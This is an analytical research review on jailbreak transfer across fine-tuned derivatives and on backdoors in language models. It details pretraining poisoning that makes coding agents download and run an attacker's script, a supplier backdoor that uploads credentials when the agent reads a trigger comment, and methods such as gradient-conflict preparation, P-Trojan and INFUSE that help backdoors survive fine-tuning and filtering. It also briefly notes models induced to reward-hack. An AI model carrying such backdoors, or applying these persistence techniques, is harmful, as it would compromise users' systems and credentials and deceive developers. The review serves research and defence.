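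The noise-trained images clearly still affected the model after full fine-tuning. However, the toxicity test doesn't measure compliance with harmful requests. Much of the flagged text was obscene, while Detoxify rated only 1.0% as severely toxic and 0.8% as threatening. The first half of the image search also trained the image to make the model produce abusive sentences, the kind of text this test detects.

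Wang and colleagues report that the attack worked poorly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to Qwen2-VL, but they give no figures. If they are right, the attack probably depends on shared lineage, because Qwen2.5-VL has the same developer and a similar purpose but is not a fine-tune of Qwen2-VL.

Weight noise has been less useful for text so far. Tan and colleagues added noise to the last layer of a language model while running GCG. The TSR averaged about 25% across their eight base models, compared with 22% for GCG alone. This was a weak test, since fine-tuning changes many layers and the noise affected only one.

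### When a derivative simply refuses less

How much harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals varies widely.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, describes an extreme case. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with a harmfulness score of 0%. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, it scored between 41% and 69%, depending on the set of examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the score to 75%. But the researchers had picked the harmless examples to do damage. Some were those whose representations in the model were most similar to those of harmful data, and others came from groups of very similar examples, such as requests for lists. A random sample would probably do less harm.

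Fine-tuning on a large general dataset can also greatly weaken a model's refusals. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 0.4% of plain harmful requests without refusing. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned its language model on the 205,000 general examples, it answered 45.4% of them. An attack could therefore appear to transfer to the fine-tuned model when the model would often have complied without it.

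In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and on legal, cybersecurity and engineering data, then ran three automated attacks directly on each fine-tune. The average success rate rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%. The published rates differ by multiples of about 1.25 points, which is consistent with 80 requests per attack, so no attack gained more than about four successes. Training on two openly harmful datasets raised the average to 42.5% and 61.7%.

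These studies used different models, data and scoring rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and that researchers therefore need to check each derivative.

Tan and colleagues used two controls that help separate inherited vulnerabilities from weaker refusals. Plain harmful requests show whether a derivative's refusals have weakened, and attacks developed on unrelated base models show whether it is easy to attack in general.

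The plain-request control isn't enough by itself. In the toy case above, an average shift of +1 raises compliance with the plain request by about 14 percentage points, but the success rate of the small-margin attack by about 31. A derivative can therefore still refuse most plain requests while becoming much easier to jailbreak. Attacks from unrelated models can reveal this, because they should become more successful too.

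Few studies of transfer have used both controls:

| Study | Compliance without an attack | Attacks made on unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Close to zero on bases and fine-tunes | Usually weaker, but often above 60% with PGP |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Scores of about 15% to 30% on the close relatives | Little or no effect |
| *Simulated Ensemble Attack* | Reported for one fine-tune: 0.4% before, 45.4% after | Not tried |
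| *RouteHijack* | 0.6% to 88.9%, depending on the target | Not tried |

A general loss of refusals can't easily explain Tan and colleagues' results on both controls. In the Simulated Ensemble Attack study, the fine-tunes trained on safety data are better evidence of inheritance than the one trained on general data, because they resisted the text instruction nearly every time when it came without an image. This suggests that their refusals were still working.

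### Similar models that share no weights

The same jailbreaks can also work on models that were trained separately. One explanation is that these models learn to represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that exploits one model's representations can exploit another's. If so, sharing weights is only one way that models can end up with similar representations.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, an earlier version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten answers,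 which is about as close as any of these studies comes to measuring a margin. They counted a jailbreak as successful on a target model if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. With lists of three, for example, one model's list for prompt A might be B, C and D, and the other's might be B, C and E. The lists share two of the four distinct prompts, an overlap of 0.5.

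The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Predictions were never poor for highly similar pairs, but their quality varied widely for less similar ones. The pattern was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Prediction quality here depends on whether the same jailbreaks tend to be the stronger ones on both models, not on the share that transfer. The researchers compared models at the layer that best predicted transfer, so the relationship may look somewhat stronger than it is.

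This correlation could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more similar. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, along with some of the student's own refusals. The student never saw the teacher's answers to harmful requests, and its weights still descended from its own base model.

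After the student was trained on the teacher's answers, the models in all three pairs were more similar, and jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This is good evidence that transfer doesn't require shared weights. It is weaker evidence that similarity caused the improvement, because the extra refusal training may have made the student harder to jailbreak. The jailbreaks that still worked on it would then be stronger and might transfer better to any model. Training the same student on a different teacher's answers would help test this.

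Attacks can also work on commercial models with no known link to the source models. Nurlanov and colleagues made attack text using several open models at once and tried it on three closed models, all now old. It worked for 82.9% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini Pro 1.5 and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. Adding source models with different tokenizers raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. As with the image attacks, making one attack work on several models seems to stop it from relying on the details of any one model.

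These rates count an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 20 different prompts works. If each prompt had the same independent chance of working, about 8.5% would be enough to produce the 82.9% figure. Attempts on the same request aren't independent, but the success rate for a single prompt is probably much lower than the reported rate. Comparing these figures directly with Tan and colleagues' TSRs, which count one prompt per request, would be misleading.

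Defenders can use attacks that transfer from large models to small ones. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks made on large models often draw unsafe answers from models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, though the rates vary. They use the small models' answers to flag suspicious prompts before they reach a large model. The small models may comply partly because they rarely refuse, so the transfer is only weak evidence of shared representations.

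Inheritance and shared representations are compatible explanations. A fine-tune starts with the same representations as its base and usually stays close to them, while an unrelated model must develop similar ones through its own training. That would explain why closely fitted attacks such as GCG gain so much from a shared base and why broader attacks gain less. If both explanations hold, a model might pick up weaknesses from a model whose answers it was trained on, as well as from its base. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, could share weaknesses with both its Qwen base and DeepSeek's R1.

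## Can poisoned pretraining data leave a backdoor that outlasts later training?

Poisoned pretraining data can leave a backdoor that outlasts later training, at least in small models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained new base models on data that included poisoned text, and the resulting backdoor survived three further stages of clean training. In their largest model, 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. But this took about half a million poisoned documents, and much smaller amounts had little or no effect.

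### How an outsider's text could reach a base model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, and no developer can read everything a crawler collects. An attacker could publish documents that link a trigger to some behaviour and hope that a developer trains on them. If that developer releases the weights, every derivative starts from a model trained on the attacker's text.

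A supplier who edits finished weights has a much easier job than an outsider who poisons web pages, because the supplier can test the backdoor before release. The outsider doesn't know how the developer will train the model and can't check whether the attack worked. But the supplier's edit affects only models derived from those weights, while poisoned web pages could end up in the training data of many base models, including ones from different developers. Models that share no weights could then have the same backdoor.

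Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that an attacker editing Wikipedia could control up to 0.27% of the tokens in Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the tokens in the version they used. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Shares of tokens and documents aren't directly comparable, but it seems an attacker editing Wikipedia could control a much smaller share of Dolma 3.

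Graf and colleagues studied comment sections instead. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages and replaced them with poisoned text in their own copies of those pages. The poisoned text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained it passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to poison a random page gets text into the training data.

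At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, and about 385 million to get 500,000. Choosing only pages with comment sections would cut both numbers by a factor of about 30. Even then, each document would be a web page with one poisoned comment, whereas Hu and colleagues used documents written entirely for the attack.

### The agentic backdoor study

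Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design but none of Alibaba's weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned.

The attack targeted command-line agents, which answer a user's request with commands that software runs on the user's computer. The poisoned data paired a trigger with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a model that has memorised one fixed command can do new kinds of damage.

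The researchers tested two kinds of trigger in separate models. One was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee might naturally include in a request. The other was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a support ticket.

They then turned each model into an agent using clean data:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, used about 150,000 examples. Some 68,000 of them concerned command-line work.
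- Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers, one safer than the other.
- Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that software could check automatically.

Each finished agent is a derivative of a poisoned raw checkpoint, so the experiment tests inheritance directly.

For each trigger, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 new requests and ran each one 32 times. A request counted as a success if the attacker's command appeared in at least one of the 32 outputs. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The appendix also gives the success rate for single tries. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

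| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
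| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

In the most successful 4-billion-parameter run with the rare string, 3.96% of single tries worked, and 20.0% of requests had at least one success. If every try had the same independent chance of working, about 73% of requests would have had at least one. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, and an attacker would have gained little by repeating the others.

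The scoring was based on whether the command appeared in the model's output, not on running it. A second model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the file-path trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string would have worked as written.

The file-path trigger didn't depend on memorised paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.0% with new paths and 92.2% with paths from the poisoned documents.

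Clean models trained in the same way never produced the command, so the poison caused it. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. They never produced it on a standard set of command-line requests.

We don't know from these checks how precisely the file-path backdoor responds to its trigger, because Hu and colleagues report no test of the same requests with another company's name in the path. The file-path requests were for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is a fairly natural answer, while the rare-string tasks were designed to exclude downloads and installations. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

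### Why chat training brought the backdoor out

Before the clean training, the backdoor was hard to see. This table shows how often the file-path trigger produced at least one hit in 32 tries after each stage.

| Parameters | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
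| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The rare string followed the same pattern in the largest model, with rates of 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

The test requests used a chat template that the raw models had never learned. Those models also scored about zero on ordinary command-line requests, so their low attack rates mostly show that they couldn't yet act as agents. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to answer a request with a command, and the link they had learned in pretraining could then affect which command they gave.

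The backdoor was sometimes visible before fine-tuning. The largest model's 30.2% average comes mainly from one run that had already reached 85.0%, while the other two were at 1.3% and about 4%. Even so, a developer could test a raw checkpoint with the correct trigger, see almost no sign of the backdoor, and release it. The backdoor would then appear when someone else fine-tuned the checkpoint into an agent.

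### Why text stating a rule worked better than examples

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two formats. The results described so far come from documents, such as manual pages or forum answers, that explain in ordinary technical prose that the trigger calls for the command. The other format was an example dialogue in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.

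The dialogues worked far less well than the stated rules, even though dialogues look more like what the finished agent will see. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the final rate for the file-path trigger was 3.2% with dialogues and 92.7% with stated rules. For the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

According to the researchers, training on dialogues teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean chat examples can overwrite, while training on a stated rule teaches it something more like a fact about which command a situation requires. Clean training can teach the model to use a command line without contradicting that fact.

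Other work makes this plausible. In a preliminary study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed cheating on tasks without demonstrating it. This training could make the models cheat more or less often. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that fine-tuning on invented documents often, but not always, gets a model to treat a false claim as true. Consistent documents that stated the claim directly worked best, and realistic presentation mattered much less.

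Training a model on documents about how it should behave can change the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents of this kind, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models could end up with different values.

None of this shows that the dialogues failed for the reason Hu and colleagues suggest. The dialogue models had rates near zero after every stage, so it isn't clear whether clean training erased the backdoor or the models never learned it well. The stated rules also came in 50 writing styles and the dialogues in only 20, so the rules' greater variety may have helped. An experiment with equally varied documents could separate the effect of variety from that of format.

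### Why capability tests gave no warning

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all later training, the models poisoned with stated rules chose the right program for a command-line task 67.2% of the time and matched the entire reference command 11.5% of the time. The clean model's scores were 64.6% and 11.9%.

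The benchmarks miss the backdoor mainly because they don't contain the trigger. The poison also displaced very little ordinary text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that, under smooth conditions, the damage from general corruption of training data to a model's predictions on clean text grows with the square of the poisoned share. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% would then cut the damage by a factor of 100. Their training runs departed from the square law, so the real decline may be slower, but damage from a 0.1% share should still be hard to detect.

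### What later training removes

Zhang and colleagues had already shown that some effects of poisoned pretraining survive. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison, followed by supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four attacks:

- A trigger made the model write gibberish. This survived in every size of model, in up to 100% of responses.
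- A trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. This also survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it extracted more than a handwritten attack did on clean models.
- The model came to favour one product over another, or to prefer a false statement to a true one. This survived too, but it had no trigger and so wasn't a backdoor.
- A trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

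The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues formatted all their poison as dialogues, so dialogues can leave a lasting backdoor when the behaviour is simple.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured their main backdoor, which also produced gibberish, at the end of pretraining and did not test it after chat training. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that backdoors persist through later training, though some researchers, including Hu and colleagues, cite it as further evidence for that claim.

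The same researchers tested persistence on a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers then brought its success rate almost to zero.

These results may be mixed because later training removes a backdoor mainly when that training discourages the hidden behaviour. Safety training directly discourages harmful compliance, as training on English answers did for switching to German. The clean training in Hu and colleagues' study did not specifically target downloading and running scripts.

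In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that was planted during supervised fine-tuning and made models comply with harmful requests. But Hu and colleagues' command backdoor barely changed after preference training on data from the same safety dataset. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a backdoor is more likely to survive if developers don't think to train against the behavior it triggers.

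### Does the risk grow with model size?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. If this holds more widely, an attacker doesn't need more poisoned documents when developers train on more data.

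The result doesn't hold for the command backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and the success rate after the clean training was 0.0% in models of all three sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 1.4%. A backdoor that produces a command and has to survive agent training seems to need far more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish and is measured straight after pretraining.

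Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Their main results support this for the file-path trigger, where every 4-billion-parameter run was much more vulnerable than any 0.6-billion-parameter run. The evidence is weaker for the rare-string trigger, because the ranges of results for neighbouring model sizes overlap.

Some of the smaller runs don't fit the trend. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. The larger models read more clean text in these runs, so the poisoned share fell as size increased. There was also only one run per size, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, these results don't show a steady rise with size or a constant effect from a fixed number of documents.

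Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison, which taught models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after supervised fine-tuning, and the largest kept about 14%. Poison written without dialogue labels had no effect left in the largest model. That poison still consisted of questions and answers, so the result doesn't tell us whether stated rules would last, but it shows that removing the labels isn't enough to make poison last.

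| Study | Parameters | Poisoned behaviour | After later training | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6–4 billion | Giving the attacker's command | Survived | Rose with size at a 0.1% share |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–7 billion | Gibberish, prompt leaks, biased comparisons | Survived | Clear only for prompt leaks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–7 billion | Harmful compliance | No measurable effect | None visible |
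| Souly and colleagues | 0.6–13 billion | Gibberish | Not tested | Constant for a fixed number of documents |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Switching to German | Almost disappeared | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.065–1.3 billion | Favouring one company | Weakened | Survival fell with size |

The studies agree that a tiny share of poisoned text can change a model, and that training on more data doesn't by itself protect larger models. They disagree about whether the change persists better in larger models. The models tested were all small by current standards, so any forecast for the largest ones is a long extrapolation.

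### Poison that gets past the filters

Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to FineWeb after the dataset had been filtered, so their results show what poison does once it is in the training data, not how easily it gets there. Judging by the runs with fewer poisoned documents, a filter that removed most of the half million would greatly weaken the attack.

Stated rules are probably harder to filter out than gibberish or dialogues because they look like ordinary documentation. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a much smaller fine-tuning dataset, with 100 poisoned examples written as ordinary text mixed into 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filter set-ups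 caught none of the poisoned examples.

Searching the training data for the attacker's command might not be enough either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) got models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to learn secret responses that never appeared in the training text. The method required knowing the model's design and tokenizer. The researchers counted a response as learned if its tokens were among the model's 20 most likely choices, so the result is far from a working agent backdoor.

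### From one training pipeline to a whole lineage

Hu and colleagues tested only one sequence of clean training, with a single attack goal. They didn't make further fine-tunes, adapters or quantized copies of the finished agents. They also left out the stage of training on high-quality text that some developers add between pretraining and fine-tuning. Commercial chat training can be much larger than the training they used.

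In a real lineage, developers train derivatives on different data and for different lengths of time. Some derivatives may never learn to act as agents, so the command backdoor would have little chance to appear in them. Others may be trained long enough to remove it. When Souly and colleagues planted a harmful-compliance backdoor early in the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced its success rate to nearly zero. That backdoor was planted during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so it may have been easier to remove.

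Random variation between runs is another reason to expect uneven inheritance. Three models with 1.7 billion parameters went through the same process and ended with rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. Each had its own pretraining run, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fine-tunes of a single poisoned checkpoint would differ. To find out, researchers would need to give one checkpoint many different kinds of later training and test every resulting model with the same trigger.

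## Can a supplier's backdoor outlast the buyer's own fine-tuning?

A supplier's backdoor can outlast the buyer's own fine-tuning, although ordinary fine-tuning usually weakens it a great deal. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models and then fine-tuned them as an unsuspecting buyer would. The attack worked in every test before the fine-tuning and in 7% to 20% of tests afterwards. When they designed the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, it still worked in 22% to 76% of tests.

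The attacker here publishes the weights, so they can test the backdoor before release. Some buyers train published weights heavily, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, so the risk depends largely on how much of a backdoor that training would remove.

### What a buyer's training did to backdoored coding agents

Zhan and colleagues used Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each ran as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to fix bugs. The backdoor made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server whenever it read a certain comment, which an attacker could leave in a public code repository.

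To insert the backdoor, the researchers trained each model on 2,345 pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair differed in whether the comment was present and in whether the agent attacked or carried on normally. They then played the part of the buyer, in two stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 records of agents solving tasks correctly. The 3,000 updates amount to nearly five passes through this data.
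- Reinforcement learning used 1,600 tasks and 150 updates. The agent earned full reward for fixing the fault and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one.

The buyer's fine-tuning tasks did not overlap with the attacker's. The researchers tested the model on 100 partly finished tasks. They put the trigger at a random point in each and let the model write one continuation. An attack counted as a success only if the model issued the upload command.

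| Parameters | Backdoor | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | Prepared to persist | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Prepared to persist | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Prepared to persist | 37% | 36% |

Each rate comes from 100 situations, tested once each, so one percentage point is a single test and the changes during reinforcement learning are too small to mean anything. The model always wrote its most likely continuation, so a rate of 20% means that the backdoor worked in 20 of the situations, not that it had a one-in-five chance of working in each.

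Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with the trigger at the earliest possible point in each task. This time, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model, and from 34% to 42% for the prepared backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. The other four rates changed by at most one percentage point. They could not explain the two increases and don't know whether the increases would happen again.

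It isn't surprising that the backdoor survived reinforcement learning, because this training changes how often a model repeats things it did during the training itself. The agents never issued the upload command in 100 matching tests without the trigger, so they probably never issued it during the buyer's tasks either, and so were never penalized for it. The reinforcement learning also had a peak learning rate one hundredth of that used in supervised fine-tuning and made a twentieth as many updates, so a longer or stronger run might have had more effect.

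*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from other agents. It found that the same type of reinforcement learning made web-browsing and tool-using agents better at their tasks without removing a backdoor.

A careful buyer might have noticed something wrong with the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 standard software tasks before it was backdoored and only 20 afterward. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none before the backdoor, 13 with it, and 27 after the buyer's training. These are weak agents, and the study doesn't show that a supplier could hide this backdoor in a strong agent without damaging it.

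### Why clean training weakens a backdoor it never sees

The buyer's data contained no triggers, so it is not obvious why training on it should affect the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues explain the effect with a first-order analysis, an approximation that is accurate for one small training step.

Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the attacker's response when it sees the trigger. A loss of 0 means that the model is certain to give it, and a higher loss means a weaker backdoor. Let L_clean be the loss on the buyer's data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Training moves the weights θ a small distance against the gradient of the clean loss, with a step size η:

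θ′ = θ − η∇L_clean

The backdoor loss after this step is approximately

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η⟨∇L_bd, ∇L_clean⟩

We compute the quantity in angle brackets by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step that helps the buyer's task raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the same step strengthens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the step has little effect on the backdoor.

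Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backdoor loss starts at 0.1, so the model gives the attacker's response with probability 0.90. The step size is 0.00005 and the quantity in brackets stays at −20, so each step adds 0.001 to the loss. After 3,000 steps, the loss is 3.1 and the probability is 0.045. With half the conflict (−10), the loss rises only to 1.6 and the probability is 0.20, more than four times as high.

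The conflict changes during real training, which matters most for strong backdoors. When a model is almost certain to give the attacker's response, small changes to the weights hardly affect that probability, so the gradient of the backdoor loss is close to zero. A strong backdoor can therefore go through a lot of training before its success rate starts to fall.

Zhan and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength as S = −log(L_bd), leaving out a tiny constant. When the loss L_bd is small, S is roughly the log-odds of the attacker's response, so it is a margin much like the one that helps a jailbreak survive fine-tuning. On the attacker's own examples, S was 10.9 for the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model and 14.3 for the prepared one, so both models were practically certain to attack. If the buyer's training lowered both log-odds by 12, the ordinary backdoor would end at −1.1,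 a probability of 25%, and the prepared one at 2.3, a probability of 91%.

The experiments broadly agree with this account. The researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. Among variants with about the same conflict, the weakest backdoor kept a 23% success rate and the strongest kept up to 95%. Survival also generally rose as conflict fell among variants of about the same strength, though not at every step. The researchers could separate strength from conflict only approximately.

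### What preparation changed

Zhan and colleagues prepared a backdoor by training the model further before release. This strengthened the backdoor and reduced its conflict with ordinary training. They estimated the conflict from their own sample of coding tasks because the attacker wouldn't have the buyer's data. The table gives both measures before and after this preparation. A negative conflict value means that clean training should weaken the backdoor at first, and a positive value means that it should strengthen it.

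| Parameters | Strength, ordinary → prepared | Gradient measure, ordinary → prepared | Final attack success, ordinary → prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 7% → 22% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 76% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 8% → 36% |

Within each model, both measures and the backdoor's survival rose after preparation. But the measures are a poor guide for comparing survival across models. The largest model had the best scores on both after preparation, yet its backdoor survived half as often as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model. All three prepared backdoors also weakened during supervised fine-tuning, even though the positive values implied that the first training step should strengthen them. The analysis describes the start of training, and the gradients change as training continues.

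When the researchers left out parts of the procedure, the two resulting models issued the upload command on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger. The buyer's fine-tuning erased both backdoors within one pass through the data. Fine-tuning on clean examples directly corrects a model that attacks on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't teach the model how to respond to a rare trigger. A selective trigger therefore helps a backdoor survive as well as hiding it. Those two models also had more gradient conflict, so attacking without the trigger may not be the only reason they lost their backdoors.

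### Other routes to persistence

Other researchers have made backdoors last by choosing the trigger differently or by putting the backdoor in a different part of the model.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) present P-Trojan, a method that searches for triggers whose gradients already agree with those of a clean task. They tested it on three small models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using a backdoor that makes the model refuse to answer. The buyer first fine-tuned on clean reviews. This is close to the best case for removing this backdoor, because the data covers exactly the task the attacker poisoned.

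| Model | Rare-word trigger | Direct edit of the weights | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 69% → 48% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 53% → 54% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 49% → 53% | 100% → 100% |

After more fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, P-Trojan still worked 99% to 100% of the time. Triggers chosen only for their success at release also started at 100% but fell to between 15% and 29%. Success at release is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. The directly edited backdoors had modest success at release but lost little of it afterwards.

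The 99% to 100% figure depends on how the buyer trains. In those runs the buyer mixed some clean film reviews into the later training, a common way to stop a model from forgetting old skills that can also preserve a backdoor. Leaving out the reviews lowered P-Trojan's success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 100% to 67%, and the model's accuracy on the reviews from 88% to 81%.

P-Trojan survived fine-tuning almost perfectly in a small classifier but did less well on a harder task. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, 52% of attacks worked after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method in the same experiment.

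Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, used the location of the backdoor instead. They worked with robot-control models, which take in camera images and an instruction and put out movements. Fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts most specific to the robot, such as the one that produces the movements. The researchers planted the same kind of backdoor in different places and then fine-tuned each model on clean data:

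- In the parts that barely change, the backdoor kept an average success rate of 95.3%.
- Spread across the whole model, it kept 42.2%.
- In the parts that change most, it kept 10.8%.

On a real robot arm, the backdoor in the stable parts scored 79.8% on a measure of how often the robot failed its task when a certain everyday object was in view, adjusted for how often a clean model succeeds. This score is less reliable than the ones from simulation because the clean model completed the three real tasks only 29.3% of the time on average.

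The method, called INFUSE, may not work well on ordinary language models. It needs parts of the model that barely change however the buyer fine-tunes it, and Tan and colleagues found no such layers in their fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-chat. But a buyer who freezes part of a model keeps that part unchanged. In Cui and colleagues' tests, P-Trojan kept a 100% success rate when the buyer froze some of the weights.

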